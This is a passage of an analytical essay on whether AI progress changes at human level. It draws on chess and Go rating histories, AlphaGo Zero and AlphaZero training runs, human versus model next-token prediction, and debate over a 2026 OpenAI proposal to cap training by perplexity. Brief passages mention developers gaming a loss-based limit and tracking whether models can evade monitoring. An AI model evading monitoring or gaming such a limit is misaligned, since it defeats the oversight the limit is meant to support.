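The second line covers the 14 years from 2006 to July 2020, when the best engine had a rating of 3558. AI Impacts' summary gives the interval as about 11 years, which conflicts with the dates on the same page and would make progress look as if it had accelerated, to 60 points a year.

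Whether chess progress appears to slow after the crossing depends on which machine marks it. If we choose Deep Blue in 1997 and assign it a rating of 2850, progress appears to slow from 51 points a year before the crossing to 31 a year after it. This slowdown comes from comparing different classes of machine, since Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess processors and the later engines ran on ordinary PCs.

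A series on one class of machine avoids this problem. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the rating of the top program on the Swedish list rose fairly smoothly by 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. It passed the best human rating in 2006, and the trend didn't visibly change. The largest irregularity was a jump in 2008, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes as worth about four years of normal progress. It reports no jump worth ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The 2008 jump occurred because the association that keeps the list moved to faster computers, which raised the average program by 120 points, and a much stronger version of Rybka happened to appear at the same time.

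After that jump the ratings hardly moved for several years. Grace, writing in 2013, saw no progress since 2008. By 2020 chess programs had gained several hundred more points, though in 2013 they could have seemed stalled a few hundred points above the champion.

All of these figures are weakened by how few results link engine ratings to human ones, because people and engines stopped meeting in serious games once the engines became too strong. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports that the notable matches between people and machines under tournament conditions over 40 years add up to only a few hundred games, with at most a dozen for any major version of a program. The US Chess Federation treats a rating from 25 games or fewer as provisional. Games between engines don't connect their ratings to the human scale at all. For this reason, Pohl (2026), who runs a long-standing engine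 test, now reports ratings as "Celo", for computer Elo, instead of Elo.

A constant error in the engine ratings would move the date of the crossing without changing the slope above it. A stretched scale would be more serious because it would change the slope. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of the engine Stockfish. The gap was 631 points when they played each other, but 379 on a list that pools many engines, so a point can represent a much smaller difference in strength in one pool than in another. If the whole rise above 2902 were inflated by the same factor of 1.7, the true rate would be about 28 points a year instead of 47. That is an extreme assumption, because the Swedish list also pools many engines, but it shows how large a change in slope the ratings could hide.

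Regan tried to put people and machines on one scale by grading their moves instead of their results. The engine Rybka 3 analysed the positions, and a statistical model trained on thousands of human games converted the quality of the moves into a rating. Chess 4.7 scored 2120 in 1978, Deep Blue 2850 in 1997 and Hydra 3160 in 2005. Ratings therefore rose by 38 points a year up to Deep Blue and 39 a year from then to Hydra, although the margins of error range from 115 to 490 points. Later champions scored no higher than Hydra, and Regan concluded that progress flattens out over time. However, the method measures similarity to Rybka 3, and Regan warns that it probably loses resolution before 3100. Playing better moves than Rybka 3 can't raise a rating, so the ratings would level off there however much the engines improved.

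Stockfish gained 94 points in Pohl's games, or about 30 a year, between the versions dated June 2023 and September 2026. Pohl plays every version on the same model of computer, so the whole gain comes from software. Grace had attributed roughly half of the historical gain of 50 points a year to software, or about 25 points. The two sets of ratings aren't comparable enough to say that software progress has sped up, but it clearly hasn't stopped.

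### Strength against computing power

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) plots the strength of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against computing power instead of time. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and a straight line accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. For 104 results in Go, the slope was almost the same, at 246 points, but the line accounted for only 49% of the variation.

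Thompson and colleagues fitted one line to each game and did not test whether two lines with a break at human level would fit better. The line fits the chess data well, so a large bend is unlikely. A small one could have gone undetected, especially since they measured performance with games against people up to 2006, the year programs passed the best human, and with games between engines after that.

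The slope also overstates the effect of computing power, because later programs had better algorithms as well as faster computers. Experiments that give the same program more time or a faster machine isolate the effect of computing power. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, the creator of the chess machine Belle, had it play versions of itself that searched to different depths. Each additional level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. One more level requires a machine about six times as fast, so this is about 257 points per tenfold increase in speed. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports the effect well above the level of human champions, where eight times the computing power gave the 2013 version of Stockfish 189 points, or 209 per tenfold increase.

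| Estimate | Where on the scale | Points per tenfold computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Belle against itself | 1400–2000 | about 257 |
| Rule that the Deep Blue team used for planning | approaching the champion | 200 |
| Thompson and colleagues' line through 31 programs | beginner to about 3500 | 242 |
| Stockfish's 2013 version | well above the champion | about 209 |

The slopes far below and far above the best human are similar, but the figures come from different methods. Other estimates are lower. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* gives 30 to 60 points per doubling, or about 100 to 200 per tenfold increase.

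Returns diminished in the experiments at levels well below the champion's. In chess, Belle's gains shrank above a rating of about 2000, roughly the strength of the best programs in 1980 and some 800 points below the best people. In Go experiments from 2008 and 2011, when programs still played at amateur level, doubling the computation added around 100 points in the middle of the range and less above that.

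Some experts expected progress to stall because of those diminishing returns. Regan recounts that in 1990 the chess programmer Hans Berliner and colleagues predicted from such experiments that deeper search, without more chess knowledge, would not produce world-championship play in the foreseeable future. That same year, the team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected that searching 14 or 15 levels deep would produce a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts. It beat Kasparov in 1997, but its rating was far below 3400.

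*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* shows how much chess progress depended on ideas by slowing a modern engine down to the speed of old computers. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 on 2020 hardware and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 home PC. The essay estimates that it would have equalled Kasparov on a PC sold in 1994. Ordinary computers stayed below the human champion until 2006, but their hardware was fast enough to pass him more than ten years earlier with later algorithms.

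### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and advance to 1 kyu, then move up through the amateur dan grades, which start at 1 dan. Professionals have separate dan grades. Among amateurs, one rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In the Ing Challenge, which until 2000 offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a handicap, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change for three years at another point. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many partly random games from the current position and favours the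 moves that lead to the most wins. Thompson and colleagues credit it with a significant improvement, which took a program to the level of an advanced amateur on a small board.

By the early 2010s the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, the first time a program had defeated a professional without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. Hassabis (2026), who leads DeepMind, recalls that the win came a decade before many experts thought possible.

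How fast AI seems to have crossed the human range in Go depends on where that range begins. Programs took over 30 years to get from beginner level to the level of the best human. If only professionals count as human level, the crossing took about 19 months, from the win against Fan Hui to the win against Ke Jie.

AlphaGo's jump happened close to human level, but this doesn't mean human level caused it. DeepMind combined tree search with deep neural networks, which judge positions and suggest moves. If researchers had made that combination work in 2005, Go programs would probably have jumped from a much lower starting point. If it had not worked until 2025, the older programs might have slowly passed the champions first, and the jump would have come above human level. If human level caused the jump, it would have happened at human level in both cases.

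The other jumps are further evidence that changes in method cause them. Monte Carlo tree search improved Go programs while they were still at amateur level, the 2008 jump in chess came after engines had passed every human, and AlexNet's gain in 2012 took image classifiers past untrained people. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that even AlexNet's gain was worth less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, although it had only two years of competition results from which to estimate that rate.

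Human level may still have helped cause the jump indirectly, by attracting money. In 2013 the leading Go programs came from individuals, pairs of programmers and university groups. A company backed AlphaGo, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. Beating a champion brings far more publicity than beating a good amateur, so a company has most reason to invest when a champion seems within reach. If extra spending caused the jump, it would largely disappear on a plot of strength against computing power. The Go data are too scattered to show whether it does, because individual programs typically fall about 400 points from Thompson and colleagues' line.

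Human Go players also improved after AlphaGo. The essayist Henrik Karlsson describes a graph in which the quality of professionals' moves stayed roughly flat from 1950 to the mid-2010s and then rose. Karlsson first wrote that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest from before AI, but later corrected this because the graph shows only the average across players. Professionals had seemed to be at the limit of how well anyone could play, yet they improved once they had a stronger player to learn from. The top of the human range is therefore not fixed, and the same program would have a smaller lead over today's champion than over the champion it first beat.

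### The record and the four claims

Chess is evidence against the claim that the human range is narrow. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, the 2,082 points between a beginner and Carlsen's record correspond to 8.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 400 million. General intelligence could be different. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, AI Impacts very roughly calculates that human brains gain about 300 Elo points per doubling in size. At that rate, the same range takes about seven doublings, a factor of about 120. Like Greenblatt's estimate from brain size, this one may exaggerate the effect of size itself. If it is roughly right, the chess range is wide because chess programs gain relatively little from more computing power.

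AI crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet but not in the board games. In the table above, crossings that began later were also shorter, which suggests that they are speeding up. Part of that pattern is an artefact of listing only completed crossings. If programs entered the human range at a task in 1998, that task could be on a 2020 list only if the crossing took 22 years or less. Slower tasks from the same period, such as driving, are missing because their crossings were unfinished.

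The number of years one crossing took is also a poor guide to how long the next will take, because it depends on how fast the inputs grow. A field whose inputs grow faster than those of chess could cross the range much sooner. The computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year. At that pace, an increase of 8.6 orders of magnitude takes about 61 years, somewhat longer than the 49 years the crossing actually took. If computing power had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, as training compute has for notable AI models, the same increase would have taken 14 years. This is only an illustration, because chess programs use most of their computing power while they play and AI models use much of theirs in training.

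It is less clear whether a general system would cross the human range the way game programs did. AI Impacts argues that if many narrow skills each pass gradually through the human range at different times, general performance won't change much more abruptly than they do. It also sees no obvious reason for a more general method to improve faster. But it cautions that hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more training data may drive progress in general AI. AI crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet, which is closer to the second pattern than chess is because a new kind of network learned from a large new set of labelled pictures.

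No task on the list stalled at the level of the best human. Progress in chess engines paused only after 2008, when they were already well above that level. Draughts programs improved for another 13 years before researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw, which is a limit of the game itself. Image classifiers improved more slowly after 2015, but the best system's error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.6% within ten months of passing the trained person's 5.1%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also notes that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which makes further gains hard to measure.

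The record shows no acceleration above human level either. In chess, the difference between 43 and 47 rating points a year is far smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings, and AlphaGo's leap began while Go programs were still below the professionals. But this is weak evidence about the usual argument for acceleration, because a superhuman chess engine can't design a better chess engine. The games could only have revealed an acceleration caused by the level of play itself. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, provides a closer test for that kind of acceleration because it went from random moves to superhuman play in a single training run, with the method and hardware fixed.

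## Does anything happen at human level inside a training run?

A single training run is a cleaner test than the history of a field because methods, computers and budgets stay the same, so changes in them can't create or hide a change in the rate of progress. The program's goal also stays the same, and engineers save copies of the program as it improves. They can then play the copies against each other to rate them all on one scale.

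### Self-play in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from the rules alone, by self-play, which means playing games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A neural network takes in the board position and produces a probability for every possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Its parameters (adjustable numbers) start out random, so its first moves are random too.
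2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. They favour moves that the network rates highly, that have worked well so far or that the program has rarely tried. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually pick much stronger moves than p.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
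4. The training program adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss l, and the loop starts again with the improved network.

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the forecast. The second is smallest when the network's immediate preferences match the results of the search, and the third penalizes large parameters.

No quantity in this training loop is based on human skill. The rules determine the result of each game, the program's own search produces the target probabilities, and the program plays against itself. Engineers supplied the rules, a network design borrowed from image recognition, and the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated, but none of these depends on how well people play.

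Playing against itself also gives the program an equal opponent at every level, so the results of its games stay informative. If it trained against one human champion instead, it would lose nearly every game as a beginner and win nearly every game once it was far stronger, so it would learn most when it was about as good as the champion. Human level would then be a special point because the engineers had built it into the goal.

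### From random moves to superhuman play

AlphaGo Zero's first full run lasted three days and covered 4.9 million games. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the two ratings below from the published graph; the other entries come from Silver and colleagues.

| Hours of training | Level of play |
|---|---|
| 0 | Random moves |
| 3 | Greedy capturing of stones, like a human beginner |
| 15 | Rating of about 2400, roughly the 1,000th-best human |
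| 19 | Grasp of the fundamentals of strategy |
| 24 | Already stronger than a similar network trained on human games |
| 36 | Stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 40 | Rating of about 4000, somewhat above the best human |
| 72 | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's learning progressed smoothly throughout training, but it didn't learn things in the order people do. Human players learn early on about "ladders", sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. Its rating could therefore match a person's while it still lacked knowledge that any person of that strength would have.

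AlphaGo Zero took 15 hours to get from random moves to the level of the 1,000th-best human, and another 25 to pass the best. Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence from mouse to Einstein would put the two players almost side by side, yet the gap between them took longer to cross than everything below it. Progress had also slowed before the program reached the champions. If random play rates at zero or below, the program gained at least 160 rating points an hour in the first 15 hours, compared with 64 an hour in the next 25.

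Greenblatt used the same stretch to estimate how much human Go ability extra compute buys. With fixed hardware, going from 15 hours to 40 means using 2.7 times as much compute. In a field of 100,000 players, the 1,000th-best is about 2.3 SDs above the average and the best about 4.3, a gap of roughly 1.9 SDs. The gain per tenfold compute is then:

1.9 / log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 4.5 SDs

In a field of a million players, the gap is closer to 1.7 SDs, which gives 3.9. Greenblatt gets "closer to 4" from this calculation, and his overall estimate from AlphaGo Zero is 2 to 4.

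He gives two reasons why the calculation may exaggerate. The first is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Engineers lower it during a run, and the smaller steps improve play. If the rate falls between two points in a run, some of the gain comes from that cut, and a run planned to end at the earlier point would have made the same cut sooner. The second is the size of the network. A network suited to three days of training is larger than the best one for 15 hours, so a smaller one might have scored above 2400 by then. DeepMind's second run, with a larger network, seems to have needed more compute to reach both ratings. A fair test would compare separate runs, each with the best network size and learning-rate schedule for its amount of compute.

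Search also accounts for much of the gain. Greenblatt suggests that without search, a tenfold increase in compute might add closer to 1 SD, about the same as his estimate for language models.

### Where the curves flatten

AlphaGo Zero's second training run lasted about 40 days, used a network with twice as many layers as the first, and ended at a rating of 5,185. If AlphaGo Zero had kept gaining 64 points an hour, it would have added more than 60,000 points in that time. On the same scale, AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, was rated 4,858. AlphaGo Zero's progress therefore slowed gradually, and its rating levelled off far above the best humans.

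Several limits could flatten such a curve. A network of a given size can store only so much, a falling learning rate makes later updates smaller, and each further improvement may need more games to find. Silver and colleagues tested how much the network matters by training four networks on the same set of games. A newer type of network improved the program by over 600 points, and using a single network to both choose moves and forecast the winner added around another 600. Changes to the network's design can thus shift the final level by more than 1,000 points, even when the goal and training games stay the same.

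Search time matters even more. Without search, the fully trained network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. So whether and when a training run passes the best humans depends partly on how long the program can search during the test.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used nearly the same loop to train AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They trained a separate network for each game over 700,000 updates, with almost identical settings.

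| Game | Program that AlphaZero overtook | When | Share of the run | Score in the final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 43% | 64% against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 16% | 91% against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 24% | 60% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish was already hundreds of Elo points above any human, while the best shogi programs had only recently begun to beat champions. AlphaZero must therefore have passed the best human chess players well before it overtook Stockfish at four hours.

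The final match scores imply an Elo lead for AlphaZero of about 100 points over Stockfish in chess and 400 over Elmo in shogi. In chess, the last 400,000 updates seem to have added only about 100 points, although the matches allowed more thinking time than the games behind the training curve. Draws explain part of the difference between the two games. AlphaZero won 28 chess games, drew 72 and lost none, while only two of the 100 shogi games ended in draws. As Silver and colleagues note, frequent draws compress the rating scale. Many players believe that perfect chess ends in a draw. If so, two nearly perfect programs would have almost equal ratings even if one evaluated positions more accurately.

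### Predicting the next word

Language models have a different goal. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an existing text by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss is the average of −log₂(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If q is 1/8, the loss on that token is 3 bits. Perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity:

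perplexity = 2^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. People wrote the text, which may limit what a model can learn from it, but the loss doesn't depend on how well a person would predict it.

Researchers have found that a simple formula describes how the final loss falls as models grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the part of the loss that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to training runs. If α is 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term.

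Suppose people would have a loss of H on the same text. The model passes them when L falls below H. As N grows, L falls at a rate of αA/N^(α+1), which does not depend on H. The curve flattens because the second and third terms of the formula shrink towards zero, leaving E.

A fitted formula could miss a small bend, but studies of the loss during training can check for one more directly. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, by Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, reports an abrupt slowdown early in training, which happens at a lower loss in larger models. If reaching human level caused the slowdown, it would happen at the same loss in every model, because people's ability to predict the text doesn't depend on the model's size. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that the loss curves of models of different sizes match after simple rescaling, provided their training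 settings follow a particular recipe. A large bend at one particular loss would disturb this match, since models of different sizes would reach it at different stages of training.

### People at the same task

How well people predict text was long unclear. A 2020 presentation estimated human perplexity at about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3, which suggested that people were still much better at predicting text. The human figure came from asking people how natural sentences sounded and then extrapolating far beyond the language models available for comparison.

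In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages of web text and guess each next token, showing them the right answer after every guess. Participants were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

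The first experiment counted only best guesses, but models learn to give probabilities to every token. No one can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word, so in a second experiment 54 people judged how likely one of two candidate tokens was to be the right one. If r(x) is how likely a person thinks token x is compared with the correct token, the probability that the person gives to the correct token is:

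h = 1 / Σ r(x)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated it from a small sample of alternatives suggested by a language model. This required assuming that everyone has the same probabilities in mind and gives the answers that earn the best reward. The method could be wrong by up to about half a bit, but the differences between people and models were much larger. People again did worse than relatively small models, such as GPT-2-large from 2019.

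One weakness of the tests was that tokens often split words in ways unfamiliar to people. The gap in the first experiment shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a model could predict well but still plan poorly.

Language models had surpassed people at the task they are trained on by 2019, though nobody showed this until 2022. At that time, people still considered them worse than humans at answering questions and writing code. So passing human level on the training objective didn't mean reaching it in the abilities people cared about.

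### A limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity to help limit how far AI exceeds human ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss, also called log-perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they described perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

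Unlike an IQ score, perplexity doesn't show where a model stands relative to people, which is what matters most for such a limit. The limit could be based on how much better models predict text than people do, but small models were already better than people at this in 2019. Developers have to test models to find out which loss corresponds to which level of ability at science, programming or persuasion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

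A limit could still work without a human reference point. Developers could agree to stop training at a certain loss until they had better ways to monitor their models, and OpenAI's post ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. This would control the risk only if models with a higher loss were less capable than those with a lower loss.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 that a model's loss often doesn't show how capable it is, because the loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss set between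 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, summarises two further objections from Kaplan. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will behave in unintended ways.

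Comparing models from different companies is harder still, since companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's total loss on a word is 6 bits. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 2^6, or 64. If it is two tokens, the average is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 8, although the model has predicted the word equally well. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this isn't hard. Measuring loss per character, for instance, would remove the effect of token length.

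A limit on perplexity might slow progress even if it couldn't stop it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a cap left developers with no way to improve their models except at fixed perplexity.

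In addition to the loss, Kaplan wants developers to track how capable models are once fully trained, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

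## Does learning from human data hold a model at human level?

AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best Go players without training on any human games. But language models start from text that people wrote, which is the strongest reason to expect their progress to slow at human level. If a model learns by copying people, it isn't obvious how it could gain abilities that none of them have.

### The case for a plateau

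During pretraining, a model does best when its predictions match the mixture of things people actually write. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved what this implies for a model that learns the mixture perfectly. Suppose that k experts supply equal numbers of examples, and that R₁ is the first expert's average score on some task, R₂ the second's, and so on. Each time the model acts, it is in effect copying an expert picked at random, so its own average score is:

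R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it. If three chess players find the best move in 60%, 70% and 80% of positions, the model finds it in 70%, their average. More games by the same players or a larger network won't change this.

A real model can do somewhat better, because the context shows what kind of writer to expect. After the first page of a good physics paper, the likeliest continuation is more good physics. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case. With the right context, a model could imitate its best sources instead of the average one, but examples of the best work are scarce. On a bell curve, about one person in 44 is more than 2 standard deviations above average, one in 740 is more than 3 above and one in 32,000 is more than 4 above. The best people publish more than their share, but they mostly publish finished work,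 without the failed attempts and private reasoning that would show a model how they produced it. The shortage also gets worse as models grow, because efficient training needs about 3.2 times as much data for every tenfold increase in compute.

### A leap followed by a crawl

In a 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's chart of the village idiot and Einstein, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued that language models quickly reached roughly human ability because they learned to emulate people from human data. In Ruthenis's account, progress then became much slower because developers lacked high-quality data. They could scrape examples of mediocre human work from the internet, but turning those into examples of excellent work was very hard. Ruthenis considered reinforcement learning, the obvious way around the shortage, less general and a less efficient use of compute. If Ruthenis is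 right, language models could have crossed the human range slowly even though it is narrow.

Greenblatt replied that the measurements showed no such break. METR's time horizon had kept growing, if anything slightly faster, after the rapid scale-up of pretraining that ran up to GPT-4. Ruthenis answered that this was the wrong thing to measure, because a single training run takes a model from random output to something like human ability in months, using only compute. Each advance beyond that point, Ruthenis argued, needs new research by people over years. Greenblatt thought that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute when developers use the compute well, though he granted that returns from pretraining might have fallen recently.

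Another participant suggested that the two agreed about the growth but were judging its suddenness over different spans of time. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that ability rises by one step for every tenfold increase in compute, and that a training run lasts 100 days. The model gains one step between day 1 and day 10, then only one more over the remaining 90 days. Progress looks fast and then slow, even though the relation between compute and ability never changes. AlphaGo Zero's rating also rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and it used no human data. The shape that Ruthenis described is therefore not evidence that human data causes a slowdown.

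Greenblatt's trend doesn't settle the matter either. The more recent models in it were also trained with reinforcement learning, which may have kept progress going just as the gains from imitation were shrinking. The smooth trend shows that developers avoided a plateau, but not that they could have done so with imitation alone.

### Predicting people is harder than writing like them

The plateau argument assumes that a model needs no more ability to predict a text than a person needed to write it. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives examples where prediction is much harder. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factorise it to know what comes next, which is vastly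 harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing the results, while the model has to predict them in advance. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a detailed understanding of that person.

The training goal therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Some readers objected to Yudkowsky's stronger statement that the task is harder than being a human. People also face tasks that nobody does perfectly, such as predicting what their own eyes will see next. A fair comparison has to specify how well the task must be done, since predicting text well enough to pass for an ordinary person is much easier than predicting it almost perfectly. Yudkowsky endorsed a reply conceding that practically every task, including chess, leaves room for performance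 above human level, but adding that many people fail to see this about predicting text.

Even so, a training goal that rewards an ability doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire it. Learning another million facts may reduce the loss more easily than learning to factorise. A model may also have an ability without showing it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can reproduce his mistakes. The audience sees only the mistakes, even though she is less error-prone than he is. To get superhuman work out of such a model, developers have to stop it from imitating the people whose writing it learned from.

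### Averaging away mistakes

A model can outperform the people it learns from by combining their answers, so that the majority corrects individual mistakes. Suppose three chess players each find the best move in 70% of positions and make their mistakes independently. All three find it in 0.7³ = 34.3% of positions, and exactly two find it in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as each player alone.

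A model trained on many players' games can hold such a vote without anyone organising it, because the probabilities it learns reflect how many of the players would choose each move. Engineers control how the model uses them through a setting called the temperature, τ:

new probability ∝ (learned probability)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as its sources would. As the temperature falls towards zero, it plays the most popular move more and more often.

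Suppose that one chess player is perfect in openings, another in middlegames and a third in endgames, and that each picks randomly among ten legal moves the rest of the time. Over an equal mix of positions, each finds the best move 40% of the time. In any one position, the specialist always plays the best move and the other two each play it 10% of the time. The model therefore gives that move a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 40%, and each of the other nine about 6.7%. At a temperature of 1, the model is no better than the players. At 0.5, it finds the best move 80% of the time, and at temperatures near zero, it almost always does.

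Zhang and colleagues tested this on real games from the chess site Lichess. They trained small language models on written records of the moves, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. They gave the models no board or rules. Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish.

| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
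| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | not above 1500 |

The first two models beat every player they had learned from, but only at low temperatures. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position and by more than 5 in some. This fits how weak players often play reasonably well until they make one serious blunder.

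Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions that many players had reached, the moves varied less when the training games included stronger players. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors. Players rated 1500 tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so they don't resemble 2000-rated players who make random errors. But something else, such as their small size or having to play without a board, may have held all three models to about 1500. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

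The experiment is direct evidence against the simplest plateau argument, since the first two models surpassed 1000 and 1300. But it also suggests that averaging helps least near the top of the human range, where there are few sources to average and their remaining mistakes are more likely to be shared. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this denoising from two other ways to outperform the sources, skill selection and skill generalization. In its tests with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped.

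A vote gives the wrong answer when most of the voters are wrong, as it would have if mathematicians had voted on a conjecture by Paul Erdős that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

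### Replacing the human standard

A network in DeepMind's original Go program, AlphaGo, became stronger when its goal changed from imitating human players to winning. It was first trained to predict the moves in 30 million positions from strong players' games, and it predicted 57% of them correctly. Self-play then improved it until it won more than 80% of its games against the version that only imitated, a lead of at least 240 Elo points.

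A closer comparison is between AlphaGo Zero and a network of the same design trained on human games. This training gave the network a head start, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. The human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves better, so learning to imitate professionals more closely wasn't the best way to learn to beat them.

In mathematics and programming, developers now train language models on checkable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with training on human preferences. People may write the problems and the tests, but they no longer have to show the model a good solution.

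This method can learn only from attempts that the model already makes. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

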